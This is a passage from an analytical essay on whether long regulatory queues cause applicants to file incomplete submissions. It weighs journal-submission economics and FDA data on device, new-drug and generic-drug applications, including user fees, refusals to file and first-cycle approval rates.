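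The evidence that delay has this effect in practice is thin. Leslie's evidence is that submissions to the top journals stayed fairly static although their prestige was rising and their delays were longer than elsewhere. That fits the theory, but many other things could have kept submissions flat. An experiment by He and Magnac (2017), in *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets*, is better evidence on a related point. They varied the cost of applying in a real market that matches applicants to programs, and found that a low cost reduced congestion without making the matches worse. This supports imposing some cost on applicants, but not necessarily a delay.

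### Whether a safety regulator's queue deters anyone

Authors have somewhere else to go, and that turns out to matter a great deal. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, gives a formula for the value of an attempt, which in simplified notation is

value of trying = *D* × [*C* + *p* × (*V* − *C*)] − *C* − *k*

Here *V* is what acceptance is worth, *p* is the chance of getting it, and *C* is the value of going straight to the next-best journal. *D* is slightly below 1 and discounts anything the author gets later, and *k* is the direct cost of waiting. The author submits if the result is larger than the fee. In the journal example, most of the cost of waiting comes from *C*, because the author postpones a sure $21,060 to try for more.

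A company that needs FDA approval to sell in the United States can't take a rejected file to an easier American regulator. If its product has no other use, *C* is zero and the formula becomes *D* × *p* × *V* − *k*. The first term is always positive. If approval is worth $100 million, the chance of getting it is 2%, and a year's wait reduces the payoff by a tenth, applying is still worth $1.8 million before direct costs. Without direct costs, no wait would completely deter the company, however weak its file.

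Waiting can therefore deter weak files at a monopoly regulator only if it costs applicants money. A developer paying interest on an empty site might not find it worth waiting for a 2% chance of approval, but easily would for a 60% chance. A company that already sells its product abroad may pay almost nothing to wait. European device makers are closer to the paper's case, since they can choose among notified bodies.

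A long wait could also improve files because a returned file would be delayed longer, an effect absent from Azar's model. Suppose three extra weeks of checking would cut the chance of a return from 50% to 20%, and a returned file has to queue once more. With a 4-week queue, the checking saves 1.2 weeks of expected waiting and isn't worth doing. With a 40-week queue, it saves 12 weeks and is worth doing. This is the reverse of place-holding, and which of the two occurs depends on whether a faulty file keeps its place. If the regulator lets the applicant repair the file without queuing again, the incentive to check disappears.

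The 510(k) program should have been a good setting for deterrence, because most of the extra time followed a letter and so fell on applications that reviewers found deficient. Total time rose by 61% in five years, yet the number of applications stayed about the same and a smaller share succeeded. If the wait were keeping weak applications out, one would expect fewer applications and a higher success rate. Rising standards could have hidden some deterrence by lowering the success rate, but they less easily explain the steady number of applications, which tougher standards should also have reduced.

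Even where waiting deters weak applicants, strong ones have to wait too. Authors and readers bear most of the burden of a journal's delay. When the English regulator took seven months to decide on replacing a building's cladding, the residents also had to wait.

### Whether a fee would do the same job

A fee raises the cost of a hopeless submission without delaying good ones, and the money can pay for reviewers. In Azar's calculations, a journal that cut its wait from four months to two and raised its fee from $50 to about $375 would deter the same papers. Fourie reaches a similar conclusion from the formula above. Waiting deters some submissions, so a fast journal needs a larger fee than a slow one to limit its queue. In July 2026, 113 of the 500 leading economics journals that accept unsolicited papers charged for submission, including 68% of the top fifty.

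*Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (Cotton, 2013) gives an argument for keeping some delay. Some authors hardly notice a fee, perhaps because their university pays it, and others hardly notice a wait. If a journal uses only a fee, the authors who don't mind fees will submit anything. A small delay makes the worst of those papers not worth sending. The journal can then lower its fee a little, which brings in better papers from authors whom the fee had kept out. Cotton proved that, under these assumptions, combining a fee with a delay always gives a better journal than using either alone.

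An earlier version of the model, Cotton's *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs* (2008), applies the argument to permits. In it, abolishing fees helps poor applicants and harms rich ones, abolishing red tape does the opposite, and either change leaves the permit office worse off. But the result depends on some applicants being indifferent to time, and the model leaves out people who need the product. If late approval harms patients or residents, the best delay will be shorter than in Cotton's model and may be zero.

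Fees, as Fourie points out, select the applicants who value the attempt most, and those applicants may not have the best work. In medicine or construction, they may just be the largest firms. An entry fee also does little to make files complete if the applicant can afford it. According to GAO, the fee for a high-risk device application was $220,050 in fiscal 2012, against $4,049 for a 510(k). FDA approved on the first cycle only 9.8% of the high-risk applications filed in fiscal 2009. Those devices face a much harder test, so the comparison is biased against fees, but it suggests that a high fee doesn't guarantee a complete file. A charge for failure, like the part of the fee that generic drug makers lose when FDA refuses a file, targets incomplete files more directly.

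### Where the views part

The views differ most on what should happen to new files when a regulator speeds up. If waiting makes files worse, new files should improve. If waiting deters weak applicants, more files should arrive and their average quality should fall. If weak files cause the delay, as regulators believe, quality needn't change at all, and better files usually come before shorter waits.

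These explanations are hard to tell apart in the data on high-risk devices. FDA's average review time for these devices rose from 211 days for applications filed in 2003 to 264 days for those filed in 2008, while first-cycle approvals generally fell, as both the first view and the regulators' view predict. The review time then dropped to 217 days for 2009 filings without a recovery in first-cycle approvals, but companies filing that year could hardly have known that review was about to get faster.

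A second disagreement concerns why applicants file too early. If they do so because the queue is long, shortening it should stop them. But some rules reward early filing regardless of the queue. A fee or levy may start on a certain day, or the first applicant may get something that the second doesn't. Applicants would then rush even if review could start the next morning, and adding reviewers would not help. One way to distinguish the two causes is to look at when submissions arrive. Rushing because of the queue should increase gradually as the wait grows, while rushing for a reward should spike just before the relevant date.

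Unclear or rising standards may also cause both the delay and the poor files. The industry groups told GAO that FDA's guidance was often unclear, out of date or incomplete, and that criteria sometimes changed when a new reviewer took over a file. An applicant who doesn't know the standard will miss it more often, and reviewers will spend more time asking for what is missing. Unclear standards would also make waiting less effective at deterring weak submissions. *Is the slowdown in academic publishing necessary?* (Leslie, 2004) showed that the effect of submission costs on quality depends on how closely an author's opinion of a paper matches the editors'. If the match is poor, waiting will discourage some good applicants and fail to discourage some bad ones.

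Economics journals have had a similar slowdown. In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison found that a substantial part of a thirty-year slowdown came from journals demanding more extensive revisions. Most of it remained unexplained, and Ellison suggested that the profession's norms had shifted without anyone deciding to change them. *Publishing Economics*, a later study in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, attributes much of the lag to authors who are slow to revise. Device makers could have cited the first study and FDA the second, since the 510(k) program had both more requests from FDA and slower replies from device makers.

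Sorting faults by whether the applicant could have known about them would help separate unclear standards from careless work. A contradiction between two pages of the same file is the applicant's fault under any standard, but a missing test that the guidance never mentioned is not. A regulator could also publish detailed guidance for one type of product only. If first-cycle approvals then rose for that type alone, with no change in the wait, unclear standards would have been a large part of the problem.

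## New drugs: did applications improve when review became faster?

American drug review is a good test of these rival views because FDA went from slow to fast within a few years and published its refusals and approvals during that time. The change began when Congress introduced user fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002), the agency could spend the money only on certain activities. The act, *Public Law 102-571* (1992), set total fees at $36 million for fiscal 1993, rising to $84 million for 1997, with equal shares from applications, drug factories and products already on sale. After the first year, FDA could charge fees only if Congress kept up its own funding for the agency. The fees would also lapse in October 1997 unless Congress renewed them, so FDA had five years to show that they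 worked.

In return, FDA promised to decide on 55% of the applications from fiscal 1993 within 12 months, and on a larger share each year until it reached 90% for 1997. In 1997 it also began aiming to decide on priority drugs within six months. Full-time posts in new drug review grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. By FDA's figures, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22.1 months for applications received in fiscal 1993 to 13.8 months for 2003. For priority drugs it fell from 13.2 months to 6.4.

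### The first five years

FDA's annual reports to Congress presented the following figures as evidence that companies were sending better applications.

| Fiscal year of submission | Refused at the door | Approved on first review | Approved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 34 | 28% | about 75% (1996 forecast) |
| 1994 | 25 | 21% | 81% by September 1997 |
| 1995 | 9 | 33% | 81% by September 1997 |
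| 1996 | 6 | 44% | 65% by September 1997, with 85% forecast |
| 1997 | 2 | not yet known | not yet known |

In its report for fiscal 1997, FDA added that applications had risen from 96 to 144 a year. Growth would be expected if waiting deters weak applicants, but quality didn't fall, since FDA refused fewer files and approved more. But part of the growth was probably a recovery from an unusually low year. For *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), GAO obtained data on every new drug application since 1987 and counted 142 in 1987 and only 87 in 1993.

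The first-review approval rate excludes applications that FDA refused to accept for review. The rate rose even though FDA accepted more of the applications it would once have refused. If refused applications are counted as failures, FDA approved roughly 18% of fiscal 1993 submissions on first review and roughly 42% of those from 1996.

The rise in final approvals also doesn't depend much on how applications were counted. FDA compared its 81% with GAO's rate of under 60% for the period before the fees. GAO's total included applications that FDA had refused to accept for review, and FDA's may not have. Companies submitted 700 applications from 1987 to 1992, and FDA eventually approved 390, or 56%. It had initially refused to accept 110 of the 700 and later approved 35 of those. Without the 110, the rate is 355 out of 590, or 60%. The difference in counting would therefore account for only about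 four points of a rise of more than twenty.

Companies also fixed their applications faster. For fiscal 1995 applications that FDA did not approve in its first decision, FDA reported an average of 3.4 months from that decision to approval, down from 8.4 months the year before. Companies took 1.2 of the 3.4 months to reply. Such quick replies suggest that the remaining faults were small, or that FDA was now explaining them clearly.

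### Refusals had only recently become common

FDA's table leaves out the years before the fees. Compared with those years, the fall from 34 refusals to 2 looks less dramatic. GAO recorded the first decision on each application.

| Calendar year of submission | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at the door | 16% | 10% | 6% | 13% | 24% | 27% |
| Found "not approvable" on first review | 46% | 41% | 37% | 34% | 32% | 19% |
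| Approved on first review | 13% | 18% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Average major additions per file | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average months to approval | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 19 |

Refusals more than quadrupled between 1989 and 1992. Over the same years, the share of files that FDA reviewed and found "not approvable" nearly halved, so the combined share of both kinds of failure hardly changed, going from 43% to 46%. FDA seems to have started refusing files that it would previously have reviewed and rejected, so the high refusal rate in 1992 reflects FDA's policy more than a sudden decline in the applications. Refusals later fell well below the 1989 level, though, so the improvement under the fees was more than a return to normal.

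Sources give different refusal rates for the time when the fees began. FDA wrote that it had refused more than a third of submissions (34 of 96, or 35%). But in November 1993 Gerald Meyer, acting director of FDA's drug center, put refusals at 19% for the year so far, down from an average of 25%, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA refuse-to-file policy*. Meyer's numbers are close to GAO's, which were 27% for 1992 and 18% for 1993. Both cover only the drug center, whereas FDA's annual reports also counted biological products. FDA's fiscal 1993 also lasted 13 months and began in September 1992, when refusals were near their peak. For drugs alone, about a quarter is the better figure for the starting rate.

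GAO's data also show that approval times were falling and applications were improving before the fees could have had much effect. Average approval time fell by 14 months for applications submitted between 1987 and 1992. The number of major additions companies made to an application during review fell by almost a third. GAO thought the process was getting "cleaner" but couldn't tell whether companies or FDA were responsible.

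There is some evidence that companies submitted incomplete applications for new drugs to hold a place in the queue. Companies that resubmitted an application after FDA refused to file it took an average of 1.7 months to do so. A company that can fix its application in under two months could have sent it complete in the first place, but a long queue gave it a reason to submit early. However, carelessness could also explain these quick resubmissions.

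### The deposit, the door and the project managers

Drug refusals dropped from 27% for 1992 to 18% for 1993. Fees applied to applications from September 1992, but FDA still had to collect the money and then hire and train reviewers, which GAO expected to take several years. Faster review can hardly have caused this drop, unless companies were responding to the promise of it. The next drop, from 25 refusals for fiscal 1994 to 9 for 1995, fits a shorter queue better. The share of approved drugs whose applications were more than four years old fell from 24% in 1993 to 10% in 1994, which suggests that the backlog had mostly cleared by 1994.

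The early drop could be due to the fees companies lost when FDA refused an application as incomplete. A full application cost $100,000 in fiscal 1993, and the company paid half on submission. FDA Law Blog's *PDUFA 1992 Summary* (2022) gives the example of a company that sends $50,000 with an application in November 1992 and gets only $25,000 back if FDA refuses the file. The company would then have to pay again when it resubmitted. A company whose file passed the completeness check but failed the review, for example because its evidence was weak, could resubmit without another application fee.

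That matches the results, in which refusals fell much more than rejections did, but a $25,000 loss is very little beside the cost of developing a drug. The penalty was also weakest for the applicants most likely to need it. A company with fewer than 500 employees and no drug on the market paid half the usual fee, and not until a year after submitting, so it would have paid nothing by the time FDA refused to file its application. For other companies, the loss grew to $58,250 by 1997. Under the current U.S. Code, companies pay the whole fee on submission and get 75% back after a refusal.

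Companies had also had time to learn from the refusals. FDA refused about a quarter of the drug applications from 1991 and 1992, and any company that received a refusal letter knew what to include next time. Larger companies would have learned fastest because they file more often.

A more lenient completeness check is a less likely explanation for the drop in refusals. FDA's review clock started when it received the file it accepted, so refusing an incomplete file reset the deadline. This gave FDA a reason to refuse more files, but it refused fewer. If it had let poor files through, first-review approvals should also have fallen.

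First-cycle approvals may have risen partly because FDA handled applications better. The agency credited its results to new staff, project managers who tracked each review, the end of the backlog and the emphasis on deadlines, but did not try to separate their effects. A project manager who notices a missing table in month three can get it from the company, and the drug can then be approved in the first cycle even though the original application was no better than it would have been before. Refusals to file are a better measure of what companies sent, because FDA decides on them within 60 days, which leaves less time for such fixes.

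### Why the gains don't show up in wholly new drugs

FDA's 2005 white paper seems to contradict its earlier reports, but they covered different sets of applications. In the white paper, the agency found no upward trend in first-cycle approvals of standard drugs from 1993 to 2004, and very little change for priority drugs. Those figures cover only new biological products and drugs with an active ingredient that FDA had never approved, between 22 and 44 a year in total. The earlier reports covered every new drug application, most of which were for new versions of existing drugs, such as a different dosage form or a combination of two approved ingredients. In GAO's data, only 29% of applications from 1987 to 1994 were for wholly new drugs.

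The two results are compatible. Suppose that 30% of applications are for wholly new drugs, and that FDA approves a constant 40% of those on the first cycle. For the overall first-cycle approval rate to rise from 28% to 44%, the rate for other drugs must rise from about 23% to about 46%. These other drugs had more room to improve, because before the fees they took an average of 2.3 cycles to win approval, compared with 1.7 for wholly new drugs, and fewer of them were eventually approved.

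New versions of old drugs also tend to fail for different reasons than wholly new drugs do. A company can control much of what makes a file complete in the last few months before submission, but the strength of the evidence for a new drug depends on trials the company designed years earlier. FDA hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to find out why wholly new drugs were failing their first review. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006) covered 77 applications from fiscal 2002 to 2004. Its final report, published under the same title in 2008, extended the study to 185 applications from 2002 to 2007, of which FDA approved half on the first cycle.

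The 92 applications that failed the first cycle had 124 major faults. Only 6 concerned format, such as inconsistent records or material not translated into English. Another 39 concerned the design of a trial or manufacturing process, 54 its execution, and 25 a failure to meet the study's goals. If a drug doesn't work, neither a more polished application nor a shorter queue can fix that.

FDA did find one improvement among wholly new drugs: more of them won approval on the second cycle. The 1992 agreement required that companies receive a complete list of faults, which lets them fix everything in one round, so this gain probably came more from complete feedback than from fast feedback.

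First-cycle approvals have risen since then. FDA reports approving 76% of priority drugs and 68% of standard drugs on the first cycle for fiscal 2024 applications, compared with Booz Allen's rates of 67% and 36% for 2002 to 2007. The two sets of applications may not match exactly, but the rate for standard drugs has nearly doubled. FDA had already set its ten-month and six-month review targets by 2005 and has not shortened them since, so something other than faster review must explain most of the rise.

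### Meetings before filing

By 2004, FDA's larger staff averaged nine meetings with companies every business day. If applications were poor because companies lacked advice, these meetings should have helped. The most important one takes place after the mid-stage trials, when FDA and the company can still agree on the design of the final trials. Booz Allen compared first-cycle approval rates with and without this meeting in two groups of applications. Rates were higher with the meeting in one group and lower in the other.

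| | Fiscal 2002–2004 | Fiscal 2005–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Company held the meeting | 52% of 46 approved | 44% of 66 approved |
| Company did not | 29% of 21 approved | 79% of 19 approved |

When the groups are combined, the figures are 47% with a meeting and 53% without, which is no real difference. The small number without meetings makes the comparison unreliable, and Booz Allen did not adjust for the kinds of companies or drugs involved. Companies may skip the meeting because the path to approval is obvious, or because they don't know to ask for one. The mix of these companies could easily have changed, especially as meetings became more common. The table is therefore weak evidence for or against meetings.

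It's also not clear what companies did with the advice. In the first study, 71% of applications with a key problem that FDA had raised before submission still had it at the first decision. Booz Allen suggested that FDA may not have made clear how serious the problem was, or that the company may have disagreed or hoped to fix it during the review. Some companies may also have wanted a full review to find all of the application's other faults before they started fixing any. Such an application is partly a request for advice, as in the account of overloaded reviewers, but these companies were filing with a regulator that had time to meet them.

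Advice seemed to help more before submission than after it. Among the 2005 to 2007 applications, FDA approved 17 of the 43 in which it had found a major fault before submission (40%), but only 3 of the 16 in which it first found one during the review (19%). It approved 24 of the 26 with no major fault on record at either stage. The obvious explanation for the gap is that applicants had more time to fix problems found earlier, though some of it may reflect easier problems coming to light sooner.

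The company's experience made a more consistent difference than meetings did. In the 2006 study, FDA approved 51% of first-cycle applications from companies that already had an approved drug and 30% from companies that didn't. When review was slow, GAO had found a similar gap in final approval rates, which were 63% for the most experienced companies and 41% for the least. The measures differ, but the gap evidently remained after review became faster. This counts against the idea that newcomers do badly mainly because they wait too long to learn from their first review.

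### Files sent at the end of the year

Companies submitted two to three times as many applications in the last quarter of the calendar year as in any other. Booz Allen found that FDA approved 26% of these applications on the first review cycle, compared with 64% of those submitted during the rest of the year. FDA's reviewers thought the year-end applications were worse. If they were right, that would be strong evidence that companies rushed them.

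Booz Allen tested the idea by counting the problems that FDA had raised with each application. The year-end files had about as many problems as the others, in the same categories. The firm therefore suspected that reviewers were the bottleneck, because many applications arriving in one quarter create many deadlines later, some of them during the summer, when fewer staff are at work. However, the count does not measure how serious the problems were, since a file that needs a corrected label can have as many problems as one that needs a new trial.

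The larger study found a smaller gap. Applications submitted in the last quarter made up 44% of the total, and 38% of them were approved in the first cycle, compared with about 61% of those from the other three quarters. Differences in drug priority, company size and company experience did not explain the gap. Booz Allen changed its earlier explanation and speculated that application quality might be to blame, but it hadn't studied quality and had no new evidence on either explanation.

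Whichever is right, the length of the queue is a poor explanation for the bunching. FDA promises a decision within a fixed time, so a company that files in December instead of February gets its answer about two months earlier, as it would at any other time of year, without moving ahead of other applicants. A date that matters to companies, such as the end of a financial year, is a more likely cause, although Booz Allen did not establish one. One passage in the 2008 report instead places the rush in the last quarter of the fiscal year, just before FDA's fees change on October 1. The fee per application rose by $95,400 between fiscal 2005 and 2006.

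### What FDA still refuses

Refusals to file have remained rare. Pink Sheet's *FDA Refuse-To-File Decisions Are Rare* describes a study by an FDA team under Harinder Singh Chahal of 103 refusal letters that the agency sent from 2008 to 2017. The letters covered about 4% of new drug applications and requests to add a use to an approved drug.

The letters listed 644 reasons for refusal, and 84.5% of those were scientific. Nearly a fifth of all reasons concerned manufacturing and quality, about 16% safety and nearly 15% effectiveness. Only 15.5% were legal points or problems with how the company had organized the file. So most of the files that FDA still turns away have serious gaps that adding a missing form wouldn't fix.

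In 27 of the 103 letters, FDA cited advice it had given before submission that the company hadn't followed. In a third of these cases, the advice was about trial design, including advice to run a new trial. A queue doesn't explain why a company would submit anyway after FDA had told it what was missing. The company may have been unable to afford another trial, or may have thought FDA was bluffing.

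The main penalty for a refused application is delay. Drugs that FDA approved after a refusal took 16 to 18 months longer than the average for drugs it reviewed in 2018. Companies once needed only 1.7 months to resubmit a refused file, though the newer figure also includes the second review. This delay probably deters incomplete files more than losing a quarter of the fee does. Companies had not resubmitted 37 of the 98 applications by the time of the study. They insisted on a full review "over protest" for four new drugs, and FDA approved none of them, which suggests that its refusals were mostly sound.

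Other applicants learn almost nothing from these cases. Companies disclosed only about 15% of the letters, and the reasons they gave rarely matched FDA's. In 2010, an FDA task force recommended that the agency publish refusal letters when it sends them, but FDA has not changed its rules to allow this. Publishing them would be an easy way to test whether applicants make mistakes because they can't see what reviewers want.

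### What the deadlines did to reviewers

Deadlines can change approval rates without any change in the files, because a reviewer who runs out of time has to either approve the drug or send it back. Two products in Booz Allen's first study seem to have failed the first review cycle only because FDA raised its objections too late. One had an unacceptable factory and lacked some data on packaging and shelf life. The company solved both problems about a month after FDA's decision. The other company resubmitted about 20 days after FDA's letter. Booz Allen thought FDA could have approved both products in the first cycle if it had told the companies about the problems three or four weeks earlier.

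Factory inspections cause a similar problem. They can take up to four months to plan and carry out, and the review clock for a priority drug is only six months. In the 2008 study, the first-cycle approval rate was 60% for priority drugs that needed a foreign inspection and 76% for those with only American factories. Of the priority drugs with foreign factories that weren't approved on the first cycle, a third were turned down partly because FDA couldn't carry out the inspection or the factory failed it. Among standard drugs, those with foreign factories did slightly better than those with only American ones, as one would expect if the short clock were the problem.

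Approval on the first cycle also doesn't mean that the company had answered every question. In the 2006 study, 80% of first-cycle approvals came with promises of further work after the drug went on sale, usually more clinical studies. In the later group, FDA approved four drugs before the companies had resolved all the problems it had raised early in the review, and dealt with the rest through such promises. This may be sensible for a minor question about a useful drug, but it lets FDA meet a deadline and record a first-cycle success on a file that still has gaps.

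The more serious worry is that reviewers approve unsafe drugs to meet a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the fee law had concentrated FDA's approvals in the weeks just before its deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA scientists disputed the data behind this finding. Even if the finding is right, approvals near a deadline may include more drugs that were hard to judge, since reviewers can finish the easy ones sooner.

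In Booz Allen's figures, applications that arrived in the year-end rush, when the most deadlines fall together, had the lowest approval rates of the year. This is rough evidence against the worry that overloaded reviewers generally let weak files through. FDA reviewers who ran short of time apparently sent more files back, and those files returned to the queue for a second review.

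## Generic drugs: the wait or the race to file first?

In 2012 Congress introduced fees on generic drug applicants to pay for more FDA reviewers, as it had done for new drugs twenty years earlier. The generic drug office cleared a much longer queue than new-drug review had faced, but generic makers still fail their first review far more often than new-drug companies do. One possible reason is that generic makers race to file first. Under a 1984 law, the first company to file a substantially complete application that challenges a brand-name drug's patents can win 180 days as the only generic seller, so it would have reason to hurry even if there were no queue.

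### How the queue grew and shrank

Companies filed 352 generic applications in fiscal 1990 and 1,103 in fiscal 2012, and FDA's staff did not keep pace. The number of applications pending for more than 180 days rose from 51 in 2000 to 2,299 in 2012, according to Woodcock's (2016) testimony to a House committee, *Implementation of the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of 2012 (GDUFA)*. Gaffney (2012) reported in *FDA Tries to Clear ANDA Backlog before User Fee Assessment* that FDA was writing off 364 applications pending since before July 1991, many from companies that no longer existed.

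The 2012 law raised about $300 million a year from the industry for five years. In return, FDA promised a first decision on 90% of the backlog by the end of September 2017. It had hired almost 1,200 people by the end of fiscal 2015. *Main Challenge for Generic Drugmakers* (Brennan, 2017) reported in April that FDA had met the goal, with about 120 files from the backlog left.

FDA's first decision on an application is often a rejection, and companies usually resubmit rejected applications. When FDA had acted on 84% of its backlog, most of those actions were rejections, according to Pink Sheet's *ANDA Backlog*. RAPS's *Generic Drug Backlog at FDA* counted more than 4,000 pending applications at around that time, about 1,800 of which were awaiting corrections from the companies.

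The wait for a first decision is now fairly short. FDA promised to decide on applications from fiscal 2015 within 15 months, and later cut the target to 10 months for most applications. But the generics it approved from October to December 2025 took a median of 26 months, according to FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report*. In December, FDA still had to act on 1,326 applications, and companies still had to respond to rejections of another 1,260.

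### How much the files improved

Kathleen Uhl, then head of the generics office, said in 2017 that about 1% of applications had won approval on the first cycle before the fees, and 9% since. GAO's *Generic Drug Applications* (2019) reported first-cycle approval for 12% of the 2,030 applications that FDA reviewed in fiscal 2015 to 2017. Trade reports give higher rates for recent years. Citeline's *US FDA Generic Drug Approvals, Other Actions Declined As Approval Times Climbed* gives 17.6% for fiscal 2024, and Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025) gives 19.9% for fiscal 2025. Lachman's *OGD Releases Official July 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) gives 16.2% for a single month.

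GAO warned that FDA changed its definition of the first cycle in fiscal 2015, so earlier rates aren't comparable with later ones. The 19.9% also has a different denominator from GAO's 12%, because it leaves out every file that FDA rejected. Of the 689 generics FDA approved that year, 137 had needed only one cycle.

FDA also gave 49 first-cycle tentative approvals in fiscal 2025, for drugs that were ready but still kept off the market by a patent. GAO's 12% includes such approvals. Most of the applications that got a first decision that year would have arrived in fiscal 2024, when companies submitted 740. That gives a rough first-cycle approval rate of 19% to 25%, depending on how many drugs appear in both counts, or about twice GAO's figure.

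The gap between generics and new drugs is still wide, but smaller than FDA officials made it look. Uhl compared the 9% rate for generics with a rate of more than 90% for new drugs. Such a high rate comes from counting only approved drugs. Woodcock testified that 95% of the wholly new drugs approved in fiscal 2015 had needed only one review cycle. Among applications, the new-drug rate for fiscal 2024 was only 68% to 76%.

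The return rate avoids the problem of defining a first cycle. The counts for the second year of the fees come from FDA's *Activities Report of the Generic Drugs Program (FY 2014)*.

| | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full approvals | 409 | 689 |
| Tentative approvals | 91 | 250 |
| Rejections after review | 1,254 | 1,281 |
| Return rate | 71% | 58% |
| Review passes per file at that rate | 3.5 | 2.4 |
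| Refusals at the door | 173 | 18 |

FDA's figures for the average generic are about four cycles historically and three in fiscal 2013 to 2017, and the 3.5 passes fall between them. So the improvement looks real, though FDA still sends back more than half of what it reviews.

Some of the improvement came from a change in procedure. In fiscal 2015, FDA began sending large numbers of questions during the review, so the same file could have failed in 2014 and passed in 2016.

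This objection applies less to FDA's refusals to receive applications. FDA refused to receive 10.9% of applications in fiscal 2017, 12.2% in 2018, 5.7% in 2019 and 3% in 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), *OGD director touts drop in refuse-to-receive determinations*. (FDA's Peter Enos gave a lower figure for 2018 but also reported a fall afterwards.) The queue for the completeness check was gone by December 2015, but refusals stayed high for more than two years. If companies had been sending incomplete files mainly to hold a place in the queue, refusals should have dropped much sooner. The delay fits better with companies slowly learning what FDA wanted, and perhaps with weaker applicants giving up, since the number of applications has fallen a lot.

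### The first files with a deadline

FDA promised a decision date for generic drug applications that arrived on or after 1 October 2014, the start of fiscal 2015, but not for earlier ones. It received four applications in July 2014 and four in August. Lachman Consultants, in *Approvals Bounce Back at OGD in August* (2014), took this to mean that companies were holding applications back until October.

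FDA approved only 8% of the 2015 files on the first cycle and rejected 72%, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug First-Cycle Approval Rates Lagging Under GDUFA I*. If the long, open-ended wait had been the main cause of poor files, these should have been noticeably better. This is probably the most direct evidence against that explanation in the generic drug record, but it has limits. Fifteen months is still a long wait, and companies had begun the laboratory work for many of these products years before, under the old queue.

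### What GAO compared

Congress ordered GAO's study in 2017, after applicants complained about the low first-cycle approval rate. GAO analyzed FDA's records of every generic drug application that companies first submitted and FDA first decided in fiscal 2015 to 2017, excluding pending and withdrawn applications. It also read the correspondence on 35 later applications, chosen for variety, and interviewed five applicants and five trade associations.

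| Files (the groups overlap) | Number reviewed | Approved on first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,030 | 12% |
| First generic of a brand-name drug | 516 | 6% |
| Other priority, such as drug shortages | 66 | 18% |
| No priority | 1,448 | 14% |
| Topical drugs | 205 | 25% |
| Eye drugs | 41 | 0% |
| Skin patches and similar | 20 | 0% |
| Never refused at the door | 1,753 | 12% |
| Refused once before | 251 | 10% |
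| Refused twice before | 26 | 8% |
| Company's only file in the three years | 114 | 10% |

The difference between first generics and files without priority is too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. One trade association told GAO that companies were rushing to be first, and GAO offered this as a potential explanation.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to file early. Suppose another month of checking would raise a file's chance of passing its first review from 10% to 30%, and a rejection delays approval by eight months. Checking saves 1.6 months on average and takes one, so a company that gains $1 million for each month on the market gains an average of $600,000 by checking. But if the first company to file wins exclusive sales worth $20 million, and a rival has a 10% chance of filing during that month, checking also brings an expected loss of $2 million,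 so the company files now. If a longer queue raised the delay from a rejection to 24 months, checking would be worth doing despite the rival.

The law sets some limits on how weak a first applicant's file can be. The file qualifies only if FDA accepts it as substantially complete, and the applicant can lose its exclusivity if it doesn't win at least tentative approval within 30 months. The backlog weakened the second limit. BioSpectrum's *US FDA extends timeline for generic drug approval* (2012) reported that applicants already in the queue got 40 months, and a slightly later group got 36, until FDA could catch up. A first applicant whose weak file needed two more reviews was therefore less likely to lose its exclusivity.

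First generics may also be harder to make. No company has yet won approval for a copy, so there may be no settled way to show that the copy matches the original. GAO reported each characteristic separately and did not adjust one for another. Its tables do show that eye drugs and skin patches alone can't explain the low first-generic rate. Even if all 61 of them had been first generics, dropping them would raise the rate only from 6% to 7%. But GAO gives no rates for drugs that are difficult in other ways, such as those with an unusual active ingredient or a built-in device like an inhaler.

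The category is also an imprecise measure of the race to file first. FDA gives priority to first generics whether or not there is a patent to challenge, so for some of the 516 files there were no exclusive sales to win. If racing does make files worse, including these files would hide part of the effect.

The wait is unlikely to explain the 6%. FDA reviews first generics ahead of other files, in what Woodcock called an express lane, yet they did worst. However, a faster review can leave a company less time to answer questions before the decision. Other priority files, of which there were only 66, did at least as well as ordinary ones.

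The race to file first can't explain most of the failures, however. Of the 1,448 files with no priority, 1,252 failed. If first generics had passed at the same rate as these files, FDA would have approved about 38 more files, and the overall approval rate would have been just under 14% instead of 12%.

### Guidance, experience and earlier refusals

Topical drugs had the highest first-cycle approval rate, although FDA classes them as complex. FDA officials thought this might be because they had recently published instructions for particular topical products. One would expect this pattern if applicants mostly fail because they don't know the standard. But GAO gives no rate for topical drugs before the instructions came out, so they may always have done better. One company also told GAO that very few of its skin products had been approved on the first cycle.

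Companies whose files FDA had refused to accept for review did slightly worse later, but the evidence is weak. The gap between 12% and 10% could easily be chance, and one more approval among the 26 files refused twice would have raised their rate from 8% to 12%. The refused files in the data had also been repaired, because companies that gave up after a refusal don't appear. The results suggest that the completeness check catches missing parts but does little to predict whether the drug itself will pass.

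GAO counted a company as inexperienced if it had sent only one file in three years, and inexperience made little difference by that measure. The measure is poor because an old company with dozens of approved drugs could also send just one. Of the 35 files GAO read, three came from companies with no approved generic, and all three failed.

In the 26 of those files that failed, FDA still had 435 faults on record at the end of the first cycle. Of these, 356 concerned the drug's quality, including how the company made it and how well it kept. Eight files had a factory problem, which automatically makes the next review take 6 to 10 months instead of 3. A company in a hurry might well skimp on this work, but so might one that was careless or didn't understand what FDA wanted.

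### Rushing to beat a date

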